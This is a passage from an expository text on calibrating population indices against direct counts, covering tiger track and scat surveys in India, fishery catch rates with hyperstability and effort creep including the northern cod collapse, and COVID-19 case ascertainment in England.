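At Tadoba, for example, crews found 0.51 track sets and 0.67 scats per kilometre. The equation gives 5.0 tigers per 100 square kilometres, compared with 4.0 from the cameras.

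The regression had an R² of 0.95. R² is the share of the variation in density between sites that the fitted line accounts for, and with a single index it is the square of the correlation ρ. Tracks alone had an R² of 0.84 and scats alone 0.30. The R² for scats was low because of one site, Corbett, which had the highest tiger density (19 per 100 square kilometres) but only 0.52 scats per kilometre. Crews at Bandhavgarh found eight times as many scats, although it had fewer tigers. Leaving out Corbett raised the R² for scats to 0.82.

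To check the predictions, Jhala and colleagues removed each site in turn, refitted the equation to the other 20 and predicted the density of the missing site. These predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the camera estimates, or an R² of 0.83. The researchers also report a predictive R² of 0.99, but this figure is hard to accept because they give the same value for scats alone, which had an ordinary R² of 0.30. Under the usual definition, a predictive R² cannot exceed the ordinary one.

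In their site-by-site results, the median prediction was off by about 36%. For Corbett, the equation predicted 12.8 tigers per 100 square kilometres instead of 19, and for Nagarjuna Sagar 3.9 instead of 1.5. Many of these errors cancelled, so the average prediction over all 21 sites was only 11% too low. The calibration was therefore much better at estimating a regional total than the density in a single forest.

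At two of the sites, Kuno and Phen, the cameras photographed no tigers. Jhala and colleagues assigned these sites low densities based on tracks and scats in the surrounding area, so the density figures there relied partly on the same index they were meant to calibrate. Leaving both sites out barely changed the equation.

### How varying detection limits R²

In *An examination of index-calibration experiments*, Gopalaswamy, Delampady and colleagues (2015) worked out the R² to expect from such a calibration. They concluded that R² is high when surveyors detect a large and constant share of the animals, when animal numbers differ greatly between sites, and when the direct estimates are precise. R² falls as the average number of animals rises.

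A simple version of the model shows why. A site holds N tigers, and surveyors record each one with probability q, so the expected count is qN. The number of tigers has a mean of μ across sites and a variance of φμ. The detection rate also differs between sites, independently of N, with a mean of q̄ and a standard deviation of c times q̄. If the direct count is exact, then

$$R^2 = \frac{\varphi}{\varphi + \dfrac{1-\bar q}{\bar q} + c^2(\varphi + \mu - 1)}.$$

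In the denominator, φ comes from real differences in tiger numbers, the middle term from chance in which tigers the surveyors record, and the last term from differences in detection between sites. Error in the camera estimates would lower R² further.

Longer searches can shrink the middle term but not the last one. Even with no random counting error and enormous differences in tiger numbers, R² cannot exceed 1/(1 + c²). This limit is 0.94 if the detection rate varies by 25% between sites, 0.80 if it varies by 50%, and 0.50 if it varies by 100%.

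An invented example shows how this affects an estimate. Two regions each have five forests, with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 tigers. On a standard walk, surveyors find two sets of tracks per tiger in region A but only one in region B, where the ground is harder.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| True number of tigers | 30 | 30 |
| Track sets recorded | 60 | 30 |
| R² within the region | 1.00 | 1.00 |
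| Estimate using the factor from region A | 30 | 15 |
| Estimate using one regression line for both regions | 36 | 24 |

A biologist who calibrates only in region A gets a perfect fit there but then reports half the actual number of tigers in region B, which is another instance of the transport problem. A line fitted to all ten forests has an R² of 0.62. It gives the correct combined total of 60 tigers but makes region A appear to have 50% more tigers than region B.

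The R² also depends on which forests the biologist picks. If the forests in each region held 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 tigers, the combined R² would be 0.32. If they held 1, 1, 2, 6 and 20, it would be 0.84, even though the average number of tigers and the two detection rates are the same. A high R² can therefore mean that detection is steady, or that some sites have very many tigers and others almost none. Jhala and colleagues deliberately chose sites from very low to high abundance, which is a sensible way to fit a line but probably produces a higher R² than a random sample of India's forests would.

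Detection varied between the sites. At the 15 sites where cameras photographed at least five tigers, the number of track sets per kilometre, divided by tiger density, was nearly seven times as high in Corbett as in Panna. The standard deviation of this ratio was about half its mean, although part of that is sampling error. If this variation had been independent of tiger numbers, the R² for tracks could not have exceeded 0.80. It reached 0.84 partly because Corbett had both the most tigers and the most tracks per tiger. One such site can raise R² considerably in a small sample. Another region may have no site with so many tigers, or may have one where the tracks are hard to find.

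### The eight-site test and the 30% rise

For tigers, Gopalaswamy and colleagues took the detection rate and its variation from large sign surveys in India. With those inputs, their model predicted an R² below 0.40 for any calibration of this kind. They compared this prediction with two datasets. The 21 sites of Jhala and colleagues had an R² of 0.95, which Gopalaswamy's group judged anomalous because its probability under the model was below 0.0001. Scat counts and camera estimates from eight sites that Karanth's group had studied had an R² of 0.0004, with a probability of about 0.08 under the model.

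This result came out in February 2015, a month after the Indian government announced a 30% rise in tiger numbers over four years. A University of Oxford statement, *Flawed method puts tiger rise in doubt* (2015), linked the two, describing the national survey as one of those "thought to be based on" index calibration. In it, Karanth, a co-author, said he did not dispute that tigers had increased in many places, but doubted that the method could measure changes for a region or the whole country. Macdonald, another co-author, said that index calibration can work well when correlations are tight and consistent.

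Luck is not a convincing explanation for the R² of 0.95 at the 21 sites, although the statement also compares a very good calibration to a lucky poker hand. With a true R² of 0.40 and roughly normal data, 95% of samples of 21 sites would have an R² between about 0.08 and 0.70. Skewed data widen this range, but 0.95 is still far outside it. A probability below 0.0001 means that the data do not fit the model with these inputs, and the problem could be in either. For eight sites the same range runs from 0 to about 0.86, so the R² of 0.0004 is almost no evidence about whether scats track tigers.

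Gopalaswamy went further in the statement, saying that "even a 10 percent uncertainty in detection rates" severely compromises the results. If "10 percent" means a tenth of the rate itself, the formula above does not support this, at least where tiger numbers differ widely between sites, because the limit on R² is then 0.99. The claim would make sense if it means ten percentage points. Around the paper's average rate of 0.17, that is a variation of 59%, which lowers the limit to 0.74.

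### The dispute over the data

The team behind the national survey replied four years later in *Twisted tale of the tiger* (Qureshi and colleagues, 2019). They criticize the inputs, the eight-site data and the link to the national survey, and leave the algebra largely unchallenged.

Their main objection to the inputs is that calibration depends on the number of signs crews find, while the 0.17 is the chance of finding at least one tiger sign on a 1 km stretch of trail where tigers live. The figure comes from a survey of *occupancy*, meaning whether an area has any tigers at all. A crew that finds one scat out of ten and a crew that finds nine have both detected tigers, but their counts differ ninefold.

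Qureshi and colleagues are right about this. The 5 km searches were also much longer than the stretches that gave the 0.17 figure. If each kilometre gives an independent 17% chance of finding a sign, a 5 km search has a 61% chance and three such searches have a 94% chance. *Prioritizing Tiger Conservation through Landscape Genetics and Habitat Linkages*, another Indian study that used 5 km searches, also attributes its high detection to their length and number. At the 15 better-sampled sites of Jhala and colleagues, crews recorded between 2.5 and 10 track sets per tiger. Missing a particular tiger's tracks by chance therefore added little noise, and the formula's middle term is close to zero. The last term remains because it depends only on how much the number of signs per tiger varies between sites.

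They also accuse Gopalaswamy and colleagues of choosing a low detection probability with an unusually large variation, 100% of the mean, while ignoring published values of 0.95 and 0.65. The journal PeerJ has published a referee report on a draft of the reply, along with comments from the second round of review that attribute the report to Gopalaswamy. The referee points out that the studies behind both values found detection to vary widely. In one, the probability ranged from 0.18 to 0.95 between parts of the study area, and in the other from 0.22 for inexperienced observers to 0.73 for experienced ones.

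The second comparison supports Gopalaswamy, since a difference between observers is a real difference in detection. The first is much weaker evidence. Harihar and Pandav (2012), who reported those values in *Influence of Connectivity, Wild Prey and Disturbance on Occupancy of Tigers*, wrote that tigers were less abundant in the part where detection was low. The chance of finding at least one sign rises with the number of tigers, even if each tiger is equally easy to detect. If a single tiger gives a 20% chance, ten tigers give 89%. Variation in this probability therefore mixes differences in detection with differences in tiger numbers, which the index should pick up, so using it as c makes a calibration look worse than it is.

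The objections to the eight-site data are stronger. A calibration needs both measurements from the same place and time, but Qureshi and colleagues found that they were taken years apart at three of the eight sites. At Bandipur, Karanth's group had estimated tiger density in 1999 and collected scats in 2006. The gaps at Melghat and Pench were three and two years. Biologists had collected the scats to study what tigers eat, possibly across whole reserves rather than only where the cameras stood. The scat rate for Tadoba was 3.6 per 10 km in the paper but 1.99 in its source. In a correction, Gopalaswamy and colleagues attributed the difference to an error in the source.

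In the referee report, Gopalaswamy largely accepts that the eight-site calibration is unreliable. He says the 2015 paper had already described its R² as anomalously low and blamed the small, unrepresentative sample. The eight sites therefore cannot show whether calibration works for tigers in general. In the draft, Qureshi and colleagues obtained an R² of 0.64 by keeping only the four sites they considered valid, but four points can produce nearly any value by chance.

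The referee report also seriously criticizes the choice of the 21 sites. The national survey had sign data for 29, but Jhala and colleagues left out all eight in southern India and, according to the report, gave no reason. They did limit their claim to central and northern India. Still, the southern sites were the obvious place to test whether the calibration held elsewhere. Predicting tiger densities there from the signs and comparing them with the camera estimates would have settled more than the exchange did. The second-round comments describe the south as the only region where both groups had comparable data, and say that Karanth had offered to write a joint paper but the other side ignored the offer.

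The report's criticism that tracks and scats are too closely correlated to separate is less convincing. Jhala and colleagues give the value of a standard diagnostic for this problem, and it implies a correlation of at most about 0.3 between the two indices.

The reply therefore does not refute the mathematical claim that variation in detection between places limits R², and that a high R² from one set of sites does not guarantee the same relation elsewhere. But the claim that the R² for tigers must be below 0.40 depends on inputs that do not describe the survey by Jhala and colleagues. A low R² also need not bias a total when the calibration sites are random. Jhala and colleagues did not choose their sites at random, so the risk of bias lies in forests that differ from the chosen ones, and R² cannot measure that risk.

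### Combining photographs and signs in one model

Qureshi and colleagues also object that the national survey never relied on signs alone. The 2006 and 2010 surveys used regressions that also included prey, landscape and human disturbance. By 2014 the method had changed again, to *spatially explicit capture–recapture* with covariates. Gopalaswamy and colleagues had themselves recommended models that fit both kinds of data jointly.

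In its common form, such a model gives each tiger a centre of activity. The chance that a camera photographs the tiger falls with the distance d between the camera and that centre:

$$p(d) = p_0\, e^{-d^2/2s^2}.$$

Photographs of the same tiger at several cameras reveal s, which describes how far tigers range. The model also lets tiger density depend on conditions at each location x, for example as

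$$\log D(x) = b_0 + b_1\,\text{signs}(x) + b_2\,\text{prey}(x) + b_3\,\text{human disturbance}(x).$$

Analysts estimate both equations together, so uncertainty about how many tigers the cameras missed carries over into the density estimates. Where there are cameras, the photographs largely determine the result. Elsewhere, the estimate comes from the second equation, in which signs are still an index with a fitted coefficient. If tracks are harder to find in a forest without cameras than in the forests used to fit b₁, the estimate for that forest is still too low.

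How much an error in index calibration matters depends on how many tigers live beyond the cameras. A referee asked for this number in PeerJ's *Review History*. Qureshi and colleagues report that in 2014 cameras photographed 1,506 individual tigers, capture–recapture raised this to 1,722, and the national estimate was 2,226. Extrapolation therefore supplied about 504 tigers, or 23% of the total. An error of 30% in that part would change the total by about 7%. The criticism of index calibration applied to a much smaller part of the 2014 estimate than the Oxford statement suggested.

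The announced rise of 30% is harder to defend than the total. Qureshi and colleagues give a standard error range of 1,945 to 2,491, or about 12% either way. If the 2010 estimate had an independent error of the same size, the 95% interval for the change would run from a fall of 6% to a rise of 83%. The two surveys also used different methods. According to the referee report, Harihar, Chanchani and colleagues (2017) argued in *Defensible Inference* that this rules out valid claims about change between the surveys. That conclusion is too strong if analysts can reanalyse the old data with the new method, but subtracting one published total from the other is not enough to establish the change.

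### Borrowing corrections from nearby cameras

Dey and colleagues (2017), Indian statisticians working with Karanth, proposed another model, which they call Bayesian smoothing, in *Bayesian Methods for Estimating Animal Abundance at Large Spatial Scales*. They start with a regression of log abundance on occupancy estimated from signs, then add a local deviation for each place, assuming that neighbouring places have similar deviations. The estimate for a place without cameras is the regression prediction plus part of the deviation found at nearby places with cameras.

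In a simplified example, the regression predicts 10 tigers for a forest with cameras, and the cameras find 14. The regression predicts 5 for the forest next door, which has none. If the model passes on 40% of the deviation on the log scale, the estimate for the second forest becomes

$$5 \times (14/10)^{0.4} \approx 5.7.$$

The model applies more of a camera site's correction to another forest when the two forests are closely related and the camera estimate is precise. This is sensible when detection varies, because a camera site shows whether signs understate tigers in its area, and the model can then correct the estimates for surrounding forests. Far from any camera, the correction fades and the estimate depends only on the common regression.

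Dey and colleagues tried the model in Karnataka. According to The Wildlife Society's *New model meshes small and large scale population estimates*, they combined camera estimates from seven sites across 5,000 square kilometres with a year-long sign survey across 30,000. Seven sites are very few for estimating both a regression and the similarity between neighbours. The Wildlife Conservation Society, Karanth's employer, reports in *Tigers, ready to be counted* (2017) that the results agreed with the numbers it expected from three decades of its own studies. Comparing the results with camera estimates from sites the model had not used would have been a stronger test.

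### The national totals

Indian officials continued to combine foot surveys, camera traps and statistical models. Gopalaswamy and colleagues (2022) count four surveys under the new system between 2006 and 2018, with the tiger estimate rising 20% to 35% from each survey to the next. The Hindu reported a total of 2,967 for 2018, and the official figure for the fifth survey, in 2022, is 3,682.

| Survey | Estimated tigers | Change from the previous survey |
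|---|---|---|
| 2006 | about 1,400 | |
| 2010 | about 1,700 | +21% |
| 2014 | 2,226 | +31% |
| 2018 | 2,967 | +33% |
| 2022 | 3,682 | +24% |

In 2019 the prime minister announced that India had doubled its tiger population since 2006. The totals from the first four surveys did double, growing by about 6% a year on average, but the surveys did not all cover the same areas. The 2010 survey added areas such as the Sundarbans, the mangrove forests on the Bay of Bengal. In the areas surveyed in both 2006 and 2010, Qureshi and colleagues found an increase of 17.6%, or about 4% a year.

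## Judging fish stocks by catch rates

Crews who count ducks or tiger tracks follow a protocol meant to keep their work the same from year to year. Fishery managers often depend on an index from people with the opposite aim, since every skipper tries to catch more fish for the same effort than last season. The index is *catch per unit of effort*, or the catch rate: the catch C divided by the effort E, which might be days at sea, hours of trawling or hooks in the water. If each unit of effort removes a fixed share q of the stock, then

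$$I = \frac{C}{E} = qN.$$

Fishery scientists call q the *catchability*. It corresponds to the detection rate in a bird survey. Logbooks provide the catch rate at almost no cost wherever boats fish. The usual direct measurement is a research trawl survey, in which scientists tow a standard net at stations chosen without regard to where the fishing is good. Their net misses fish too, so a survey usually measures the trend in a stock better than its size.

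Catch rates mislead when q changes with the number of fish, which makes the relation curved, and when q rises over time because boats become more efficient. Hoyle (2024), in *Effort creep in longline and purse seine CPUE and its application*, a paper written for the commissions that manage tuna fishing, separates the two with a power curve:

$$I = aN^{\beta}.$$

The exponent β describes the curvature, and gains in efficiency raise a.

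### When the catch rate falls more slowly than the stock

With β equal to 1, the catch rate is proportional to the stock. With β below 1, it falls more slowly than the stock does, which fishery scientists call *hyperstability*. At β = 0.7, a stock that has lost 90% of its fish has a catch rate of 0.1^0.7, or about 20%, of the original. A manager who assumes proportionality will therefore think that 20% of the fish remain, twice the true number.

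| Fall in the stock | Fall in the catch rate at β = 1 | At β = 0.7 | At β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 38% | 24% |
| 75% | 75% | 62% | 43% |
| 90% | 90% | 80% | 60% |

The best-known estimates of β come from Harley, Myers and Dunn (2001), in *Is catch-per-unit-effort proportional to abundance?*. They compiled 297 series that pair commercial catch rates with research trawl surveys. The average β was between 0.64 and 0.75 for cod, for flatfish and for the wider order that includes cod. Random error in the surveys could by itself flatten the fitted curve and make catch rates look hyperstable. Harley and colleagues used models that allow for observation error, and their simulations suggest that this method overestimates β by about 10%. The true averages would then be nearer 0.58 to 0.68.

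An average β is still a poor correction for any single stock. Cod were the least hyperstable group, yet 76% of the fitted distribution of β for cod lay below 1. If that distribution is roughly normal around 0.75, its standard deviation is about 0.35. About one cod series in six would have a β below 0.4, and nearly one in four would have a β above 1, meaning that the catch rate falls faster than the stock. A manager who uses the average cannot tell from the catch rates alone which kind of stock they are managing.

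Catch rates are also noisy. The most precise ones, for flatfish, had a median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of about 0.42. At that level, a catch rate has to change roughly threefold between two individual years to stand out clearly from the noise.

Hyperstability arises because fish and boats end up in the same places. Suppose a stock occupies 100 equal squares of sea, with 10 tonnes of fish in each. As the stock declines, the remaining fish withdraw to the 20 best squares, which still hold 10 tonnes each. A survey vessel that tows in squares picked at random from all 100 correctly records a fall of 80%. Skippers fish only in the 20 full squares, so their catch rate does not change. If the remaining fish had spread out evenly instead, both the survey and the catch rate would have shown the fall.

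Schooling fish come close to this extreme. In *Density dependence of catchability coefficient in the California Pacific sardine*, MacCall examined a mobile fleet that was well informed about where the schools were. Between 1941 and 1944, the estimated sardine population fell by 68%, from 15.5 billion fish to 5.0 billion, while the catch per unit of effort fell by about 40%. MacCall's fit for the eight seasons from 1937 to 1944 corresponds to a β of 0.39.

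That figure is less secure than the trawl comparisons because MacCall had no separate survey. He calculated both catchability and population from the same estimates of how fast fishing was killing sardines. An estimate that is too high by chance raises the catchability and lowers the population, so random data would also produce some of this pattern. MacCall pointed out the problem and assumed its effect was minor.

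### How fast boats become more efficient

*Effort creep* is an unrecorded rise in a fleet's average fishing power, so that one day or one hook catches more than it used to from the same stock. Hoyle cites an estimate that, during the 1950s, better radio communication doubled the fishing power of Japanese purse seiners, which surround schools of fish with a net. More often, the gains are small and gradual. In Australia's northern prawn fishery, a satellite positioning receiver raised a trawler's fishing power by 4%. Adding a plotter, which draws the boat's track, brought the total gain to 7% in the first year, 9% in the second and 12% in the third, as skippers learned to use it.

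The table lists yearly rates from fleet studies that Hoyle collected. The last column compounds each rate over the period of its study.

| Fleet | Period | Rise in fishing power per year | Rise over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese longliners, western equatorial Pacific, bigeye tuna | 1980–1998 | 0.47% | 9% |
| The same fleet, yellowfin tuna | 1980–1998 | 1.4% | 28% |
| US, Korean, Taiwanese and Japanese purse seiners, western and central Pacific | 1993–2010 | 3.8% | 89% |
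| Purse seiners in the waters of Pacific island states | 2006–2018 | 3% to 6% | 43% to 101% |

Longliners trail thousands of baited hooks and wait, whereas purse seiners have to find schools, and search technology has improved quickly. But part of the gap between the two comes from how analysts estimated the longline rates. They compared catch-rate trends with and without an adjustment for which vessel was fishing. This captures the replacement of old vessels by better ones, but not new equipment on existing vessels, better satellite maps or shared information about where the fish are. Hoyle thinks vessel replacement probably accounts for less than half of the total.

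Reviews of many fisheries give somewhat higher figures than the longline studies. Eigaard and colleagues found an average of 3.2% a year, and most of the 51 estimates that Palomares and Pauly collected were between 2% and 4%. Rates were lower in longer studies. Palomares and Pauly's fitted curve gives about 4.3% a year for a ten-year study and 2.4% for a thirty-year one. They suspect that researchers tend to publish when an effective new device has just arrived, which would make the rates from short studies too high. Hoyle adds that long studies leave out more of the small improvements, which would make their rates too low. Both explanations are plausible, so it is risky to apply a rate from a ten-year study to half a century, or to treat the long-run figures as complete.

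Even at a modest 2% a year, fishing power rises by a factor of 1.02^30, or 1.81, in thirty years, so the catch rate overstates the stock by about 80% relative to the first year. If the stock halves over those years, the catch rate falls by only 9%. If the catch rate is also hyperstable, with a β of 0.7, it rises by 11% despite the same decline in the stock.

Hyperstability and effort creep are hard to tell apart while a stock is shrinking, because both make catchability rise. With a β of 0.7, a 90% decline over thirty years doubles catchability, as would effort creep of 2.3% a year without hyperstability. The two can be distinguished only if the stock recovers, because hyperstability reverses as the fish spread out again, while the boats keep their equipment.

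Catchability can also fall. Fish that escape a hook may learn to avoid the next one, and boats remove the boldest fish first. Longline catch rates for tuna dropped in the early 1950s by more than the small catches of the time could explain, and Hoyle lists such effects among the possible reasons. A correction that assumes catchability always rises would therefore be wrong for some periods, particularly at the start of a fishery.

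### Northern cod

Both problems affected the cod off southern Labrador and north-eastern Newfoundland. Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, describe the fishery for these cod as the largest cod fishery in the world. By the 1980s, assessors there had several indices that disagreed with one another.

The offshore trawlers had the most encouraging catch rates. Rose and Kulka (1999), in *Hyperaggregation of fish and fisheries*, traced this to the Bonavista corridor, a route that cod use to cross the continental shelf. Migrating cod began to gather there in the late 1980s. By the spring of 1990, about 450,000 tonnes of them occupied 7,000 square kilometres, at four times the densities of the 1980s. Through 1992, the abundance of cod fell fivefold, but densities in the corridor remained high and the trawlers' catch rates rose. Farther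 north, where cod did not gather like this, density and catch rates both declined with the stock. The trawlers' catch rates were a good index of the fish around each boat but were no use for estimating the size of the stock.

A power curve could not have corrected this, because with any positive β the catch rate falls when the stock falls. Applying a typical β of 0.7 to the corridor would have increased the error by turning a 20% rise in the catch rate into an estimated 30% rise in the stock.

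Inshore fishers, who use traps and gillnets that stay in place and cannot follow the fish, saw their catch rates decline. *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics of Canadian inshore fisheries* reports that catch rates fell 40% in traps and 75% in gillnets over the twelve years ending the year before the fishery closed. The cod within the fishers' reach probably declined more steeply than this, because over the same years the fishers switched to smaller mesh and larger traps and left their nets in the water longer. However, these findings rely on fishers' own recollections and reports, and inshore waters hold only part of the stock.

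The research surveys help explain how both groups could be right. According to *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod*, tows that caught under 100 kg rose from 76% in 1981 to 97% in 1992, while tows of 100 to 500 kg fell from 22% to 2%. Tows of over 500 kg stayed at about 1.5% until 1992 and then disappeared. If the three classes averaged 30, 250 and 1,000 kg (invented values), the mean survey tow would have fallen from 93 kg to 49 kg. A trawler crew that could find the dense patches would have noticed no decline, because there were as many of those patches as before.

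Assessors had used trawler effort to calibrate their stock estimates since the late 1970s. Between 1987 and 1989 they reduced those estimates sharply. U.S. GLOBEC's *Northern Cod* attributes the reduction partly to a new evaluation of the survey data and partly to assessors' declining confidence in commercial catch rates, because the fleet's technology had changed. On this account, most of the drop came from how assessors weighed their evidence, and it was a mistake to believe that the stock had collapsed by then. The surveys do show a gradual loss of medium-density tows over the decade, so the earlier estimates probably also missed a real decline.

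The government closed the commercial fishery in 1992, and it was still closed when Shelton, Stansbury and colleagues (1996) reviewed the stock in *An assessment of the cod stock in NAFO Divisions 2J+3KL*. *The dynamics of fish populations at low abundance* records that tens of thousands of people lost their work and that the collapse called the developing science of stock assessment into question.

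Researchers still disagree about how much of this to blame on catch rates. Rose and Kulka argue that misreading them contributed to overestimates of the stock, inflated quotas and unsustainable fishing. Walters and Maguire (1996), in *Lessons for stock assessment from the northern cod collapse*, also attribute overfishing to optimistic assessments, though assessments can be wrong for reasons other than catch rates. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* (2005) argues that nobody had checked all the supposed lessons of the collapse against the data. It compares estimates of the historical stock from research surveys alone with estimates that also use catch rates. This is a good way to isolate the effect of the catch rates, because the survey data had also needed revision, so the difference between the old and new official estimates reflects both errors.

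Researchers also disagree about why the cod were so concentrated in the south. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* found no shift in distribution to accompany the southward changes in biomass. Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000), in *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)*, concluded that the fish did move south in the early 1990s and that boats had not simply fished out one local group after another. The answer affects how much correcting the catch rates could have helped. If boats emptied the northern grounds first, a map of catch rates by area would have revealed the decline early. If the fish moved because of conditions at sea, such as colder water, the relation between catch rate and stock depended on those conditions, and a curve fitted in one decade might not have held in the next.

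### Three remedies and what they need

Assessors have not agreed on how to handle catchability that changes over time. SEDAR reviews fish assessments in the southeastern United States, and its *Addressing time varying catchability* reports that the SEDAR steering committee called a special workshop because there was so little agreement. A 2009 review by Wilberg and colleagues, which Hoyle draws on, recommends assuming by default that catchability varies over time and trying several ways of including that variation in an assessment.

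The most common remedy is to standardise effort. Analysts regress the logarithm of each trip's catch rate on the year, vessel, gear, place and season, then use the year effects as the corrected index. They can compare boats without a survey because boats that fish the same water in the same year are fishing the same stock. MacCall made a simple version of this correction when he converted the sardine fleet's effort from boat-months to ton-months, because the average boat's capacity had grown from about 60 tons in the early 1930s to 120 in 1946.

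Standardising catch rates works only if boats differ. If every vessel switches to a better line in the same season, the regression cannot separate the effect of the new line from that of a good year for fish. It also cannot adjust for factors nobody records, such as a skipper's growing skill with a plotter. Splitting the data by area helps correct for boats concentrating in the best areas, but only while some boats still visit the poor ones. Once they stop, somebody has to survey the poor areas or guess how few fish they hold.

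Another approach is to model q with covariates inside the assessment, for example as

$$\log q_t = c_0 + c_1 \times \text{share of boats with sonar}_t + c_2 \times \text{water temperature}_t.$$

Water temperature goes up and down, so a few decades of data may be enough to estimate its coefficient if a survey covers both warm and cold years. The share of boats with sonar usually only rises. If the stock declines over the same years, a strong sonar effect with a shrinking stock can fit the catch rates as well as a weak effect with a stable stock. A survey covering the years when sonar was spreading would distinguish between these explanations, as would a fair comparison between boats with and without sonar.

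The most flexible remedy lets q change from year to year without specifying a cause, often as a *random walk*, in which each year's value is the previous year's plus a random step. This method can follow changes that nobody thought to record, but it needs an independent survey more than the other remedies do, because catch rates alone cannot show whether q is rising by 2% a year or the stock is doing 2% better each year.

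Assessment models also use other data, mainly the total catch and the ages of the fish in it. These data rule out some population histories, since boats cannot catch more fish than there were. But a model can often fit a false trend by changing the number of young fish that join the stock, or the rate at which fish die of natural causes, and scientists rarely observe either directly. Northern cod is an example of how much depends on such assumptions. Myers and Cadigan report that biologists blamed the collapse on higher natural mortality after an analysis that assumed survey errors were independent between age groups. That assumption is doubtful, because a survey that happens to tow through a dense school will overstate several age groups at once. Myers and Cadigan built a model to test the biologists' conclusion.

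With a survey index S that has a constant catchability, the stock cancels when analysts divide one index by the other:

$$\frac{I_t}{S_t} = \frac{q_t N_t}{q_S N_t} = \frac{q_t}{q_S}.$$

Any trend in this ratio is a trend in the fleet's catchability, but detecting it takes many years of data. Suppose that the catch rate has a yearly error of 42%, the level of the best flatfish series, that the survey has an error of 30%, and that errors in different years are independent. After twenty years, the estimate of the creep has a standard error of about 2 percentage points a year, which is too large to detect a creep of 2%. After thirty years, the standard error is about 1.1 points. The survey's methods also have to stay constant. The Canadian cod survey changed its vessel and gear in 1995, so later results can't be compared directly with those from earlier years.

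### Trying the remedies on tuna

Most tuna fisheries have no independent survey, so assessors have tested corrections to their catch rates by other means. In a 2018 study, Kolody compared the catch rates of Indian Ocean purse seiners with those of longliners inside an existing assessment model. The purse seiners' fishing power rose relative to the longliners' by 1.25% a year for yellowfin and 4.1% a year for bigeye. Hoyle considers such comparisons the best method available, but they measure only the difference between two fleets. If longliners also improved by 1% a year, the purse seiners improved by roughly 2.3% and 5.1%. Kolody used the same measure of effort for both species, so the large gap between them suggests that the result depends on more than the boats.

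The 2021 yellowfin assessment used this kind of comparison to correct the purse seine index. Assessors adjusted the index for a creep of 3.15% a year, which brought its trend into line with that of the longline index. After that adjustment, the purse seine data could add little to what the longline data already showed about the long-term trend. Independent reviewers later recommended leaving the purse seine index out.

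For longliners, assessors have mostly rerun their models with an assumed yearly rise in fishing efficiency. In the 2022 Indian Ocean bigeye assessment, adding a rise of 1% a year lowered the longline indices by a further 33% and put the stock at 17% of its unfished size instead of 27%. A similar run for yellowfin lowered the catch rates at the end of the series by 40% to 50%. These runs show that the assumed rise, which no tuna survey can check, may affect the estimate more than the sampling error that assessors normally report, but they do not test whether 1% is the right rate.

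Practice has changed slowly. Assessors of southern bluefin tuna have included creep of 0.5% a year since at least 2005. For the tropical species, nearly all the final assessments that Hoyle tabulates assume no longline creep. One exception is a 2024 assessment of eastern Pacific bigeye, which includes runs with 0%, 1% and 2%. In 2020, members of the Indian Ocean commission's working group could not agree on how to treat the purse seine index for skipjack tuna, and the assessment used alternatives of 0% and 1.25%.

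Hoyle argues that 0% annual growth in fishing power is rarely plausible and proposes running longline assessments with at least 0.5% and 1.5% a year, plus more where the index does not adjust for vessel replacement. This is better than assuming zero because the true rate is unknown, but the range is wide. From 1979 to 2023, the lower rate raises fishing power by 25% and the higher one by 93%. If the catch rate were the same in both years, the stock would have fallen by 20% under the lower rate and 48% under the higher one.

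Some models give impossible results when assessors add creep. Hoyle warns against concluding that the creep must be wrong, because the model's assumptions about growth, movement or reproduction may be at fault. The warning is fair, but it makes a poor fit weak evidence against an assumed rate of creep, and assessors could end up adjusting other assumptions until any rate fits.

A new direct measurement, *close-kin mark–recapture*, would be more useful. Geneticists can now identify parents and their offspring among sampled fish, and the fewer adults there are, the more likely a randomly chosen adult and young fish are to be parent and offspring. Finding such a pair is like photographing the same tiger twice, and the method does not depend on how efficiently the boats fish. Hoyle expects southern bluefin tuna to provide the first comparison with longline catch rates, though the genetic series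 will need years of data before it can show a trend.

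## Estimating infections from test results

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments mostly tracked infections by counting positive tests. The count came out daily and covered every town, but it included infected people only if they could get a test, chose to take it and had the result reported. The detection rate q is the share of infections that became recorded cases. Any drift in q changes the case count in a way that looks like a change in the epidemic.

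Researchers can estimate q for England because two surveys there tested random samples of people, whether or not they had symptoms. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) began its COVID-19 Infection Survey in April 2020, picking households from address lists and testing the same people repeatedly. The REACT-1 study drew a new sample from the health service's patient register about once a month between May 2020 and March 2022, with 95,000 to 175,000 people in each round.

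*Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 infection hospitalisation and infection fatality ratios over 23 months* (Eales, Haw and colleagues, 2023) compared REACT-1 with recorded cases. *The local burden of disease during the first wave* did the same with the ONS pilot survey. *The estimated disease burden of acute COVID-19 in the Netherlands in 2020* pooled nine ONS estimates from autumn 2020.

| Period | Random survey | Share of infections recorded | Infections per recorded case |
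|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2020 | REACT-1 | about 20% | 5 |
| May–June 2020 | ONS pilot | 25% (13% to 58%) | 4 (1.7 to 7.7) |
| August–December 2020 | REACT-1 | about 30% | 3.3 |
| September–November 2020 | ONS | 38.7% (36.1% to 41.4%) | 2.6 |
| January–July 2021 | REACT-1 | 57.6% | 1.7 |
| September 2021–March 2022 | REACT-1 | 33.8% | 3.0 |

The share first rose after 2 July 2020, when England opened testing to the wider community. Until then, testing had mainly served clinical needs. The share climbed steeply again between May and July 2021, as the Delta variant took over. Eales and colleagues suggest that Delta may have caused symptoms more often, or that people were using more lateral flow tests, which are rapid tests done at home. The share then fell sharply between December 2021 and March 2022, when the Omicron variant caused so many infections that rapid tests ran short.

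In *Ascertainment rate of SARS-CoV-2 infections from healthcare and community testing*, Colman, Puspitarani and colleagues used the ONS survey to further break down the share of infections that testing detected. The share was lowest among the youngest children, who are less likely to develop symptoms, and rose among schoolchildren after March 2021, when schools reopened with mass testing. It fell substantially for BA.2, a form of Omicron that spread when tests were no longer free. In the United States, many people who tested positive at home were never officially counted. *Data-driven mechanistic framework with stratified immunity and effective transmissibility* uses survey data on home testing to adjust its recorded share from October 2021.

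These changes were large enough to hide the course of the epidemic. If the number of infections had been the same in all three main REACT-1 periods, recorded cases would still have doubled between 2020 and the first half of 2021, then fallen by about 40%.

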